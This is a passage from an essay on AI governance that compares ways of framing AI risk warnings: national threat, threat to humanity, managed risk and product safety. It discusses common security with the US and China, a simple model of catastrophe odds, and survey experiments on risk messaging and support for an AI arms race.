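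*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds a practical reason for common security, which is that governments don't know what their rivals know. In 2023, American officials discovered that a hacking group called Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Secrecy also keeps a government's own analysts from learning everything their side knows. A government that can't tell whether it is ahead shouldn't stake its survival on winning. But the same uncertainty makes cheating easier to hide, so common security needs inspections at least as much as an ordinary treaty does.

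The Cold War is a modest precedent. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they agreed to destroy all their medium-range ground-based missiles and allowed each other's inspectors to check. A Soviet member of Palme's commission had advised Gorbachev, so the commission's idea may have helped. But both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and continued to rely on them.

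Common security for AI might mean that the United States and China warn each other about accidents, use the same tests for dangerous abilities and eventually inspect each other's largest data centers. This would reduce the fear behind the race more directly than any of the other proposals. But it would require the leading country to give up the hope of winning, and it wouldn't stop companies in the same country from racing each other unless the two governments also agreed on limits for their own laboratories.

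### One test result, written four ways

An invented example shows how much wording can change the response a warning calls for. A company gives a new model to 40 people with no training in biology and asks them to plan a laboratory procedure that could help someone make a dangerous virus. With the model's help, they get an average of 14 of the 20 steps right. A similar group using only a search engine averages 6. Experts believe serious danger begins at about 16 correct steps.

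Someone who sees AI as a national threat might write: "Terrorists and hostile states could use this model to attack Americans. The government must secure it before China steals it." The president and the intelligence agencies could act quickly on this warning. They might order the company to guard the model's weights, which would protect other countries too. But they might also decide that the United States needs a more powerful model than China's.

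An appeal on behalf of humanity might read: "An engineered epidemic would cross every border. All countries must stop training models like this until they can show that they are safe." No single government can grant this request. If governments do nothing, someone who believes the warning may conclude that careful people should build a safer model first.

The same writer could tell a regulator, "The next model will probably do better. Every developer should run this test, and add safeguards if users get more than 10 steps right." This model scored 14, which is below the danger point of 16, but it would still need safeguards because the limit of 10 leaves a margin. The regulator would have to keep revising the test, and companies might treat a passing score as permission to speed up.

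Someone could also warn about AI as an ordinary product safety problem: "This product could injure people. The company should fix it before selling it, and pay for any harm it causes." The company, a consumer agency or a court could act on this under familiar rules. But product law mostly deals with accidents, and here the customer may intend harm. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, either. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably argue for safeguards outside the model, because it can't reliably tell a student from an attacker. They would screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these defenses.

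| Version | Who must act | What it asks for | How it could still speed up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National threat | President, military and intelligence agencies | Secrecy and control of the model | Officials want a better model than the rival's |
| Threat to humanity | Several powerful governments | A joint halt | Worried people build a "safer" model if the halt fails |
| Managed risk | Legislators and a regulator | Tests and safeguards for all developers | Companies treat a pass as permission to hurry |
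| Product safety | The company, courts and consumer agencies | A fix, and payment for harm | Safer products attract more customers |

Any of the four versions of the warning can include a request for DNA screening. A speaker who mainly wants screening therefore has little reason to mention China, unless the officials who must approve screening will listen only to arguments about China.

### If the danger is extreme and near

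Critics of these alternatives object that calm language could be badly misleading. If AI may kill everyone within a few years, a warning that sounds like an ordinary product-safety notice understates the danger, and legislators will treat it like one. Narayanan and Kapoor unintentionally support this objection by conceding that the American government is bad at ordinary policymaking and has not acted even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency requirements. Asking such a government to use its normal procedures may achieve nothing.

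Whether emergency language is worth its risks depends on how dangerous AI is and how often such language works. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each year until good rules exist, and that routine language produces the rules in three years. Emergency language produces them in six months if it works, but if governments respond by competing with a rival, the rules take six years. The chance of catastrophe before the rules exist is then about 27 percent with routine language, 5 percent if emergency language works and 47 percent if it fails. Emergency language is the better choice only if it has nearly an even chance of working. If failure also speeds up AI and raises the yearly risk to 15 percent, emergency language needs about a 62 percent chance of working.

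The answer changes if the danger is much greater. If the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent each year, emergency language is worth trying with just a 16 percent chance of working. Even if failure raises the yearly danger to 75 percent, an 18 percent chance is enough, because waiting three years would probably end in catastrophe anyway. These numbers are invented, but they help explain the disagreement about language, which is largely a disagreement about the danger. Yudkowsky expects disaster and calls for a shutdown, while people who expect gradual change prefer ordinary law.

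Defenders of calmer language can reply that alarming words often fail to produce emergency action. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* points out that people often describe climate change as an apocalypse, yet governments rarely take exceptional measures and mostly manage it piece by piece as a risk. By contrast, governments protected the ozone layer without believing that humanity might end.

A speaker can describe an extreme danger and still ask for ordinary measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists. In their 2024 statement from Beijing, the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", but asked for joint research and international governance, not emergency powers. This approach avoids understating the danger, but it doesn't make a legislature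 move faster, and a listener could still take the warning as a reason to build AI first.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to prepare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that waiting for definitive evidence may be dangerous. It advises officials to ask what evidence would change their minds, whether it will arrive in time, and whether they can get it sooner. In the biology example, a regulator could decide now that a score of 16 would stop a model's release, instead of arguing about it after the test. The federation also wants several layers of defense, and says that resilience should not become an excuse for ignoring dangers that developers could prevent. It would delay broad access to abilities that mainly help attackers, though Narayanan and Kapoor think such a delay would gain a few months at best.

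### What experiments show about the messages

Few experiments have tested how warnings about AI affect support for regulation, and even fewer have tested how they affect support for racing. The best evidence concerns the narrower question of whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current problems. This weakens the complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from other concerns, at least among the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open whether the warnings affect what institutions fund or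 regulate.

A warning can worry people without moving them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize. Warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and struggle to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They also report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 open letters about AI risk, and rose in August 2025 after news stories linked chatbots to suicides.

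Trippenbach and colleagues mostly work in campaigning and policy, and want the public to demand rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. Their strategy may not produce those rules, because voters who worry about children may be satisfied with age limits on chatbots. Warning about job losses can also advertise AI to employers as a way to replace workers.

The most relevant experiment on racing is an old one, from GovAI's January 2019 report *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Researchers described an emerging AI arms race to Americans and randomly assigned some of them to also read a short news article. One article said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would cause a catastrophic war, and a third quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. The researchers then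 asked whether the country should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The article about staying ahead of China didn't measurably increase support for racing, and the appeal to common humanity didn't reduce it. This gives some support to warnings about the race itself, which none of the four versions of the biology example contains. But participants read one short article, years before ChatGPT. Many also saw no conflict between cooperation and more military investment, and 29 percent of those who favored cooperation favored both.

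Later tests are too small or too different to settle the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* or one of three other texts, to compare their reactions to different arguments for AI safety. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal test of 42 people from an online group. About half first imagined being the US president and hearing of a Chinese AI breakthrough, and then everyone estimated how likely the two countries were to cooperate. Predicting cooperation is different from supporting it, and 42 volunteers from one group don't represent the public.

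These experiments also tested the wrong audience for much of the question. Voters can make racing easier or harder, but investors, researchers and officials founded the laboratories and wrote the orders. An experiment could show each official one of the four versions of the biology warning at random and ask which budget or rule they would support. Officials may answer a survey differently from how they would act in a crisis, but the results would still be better evidence than anyone has now.
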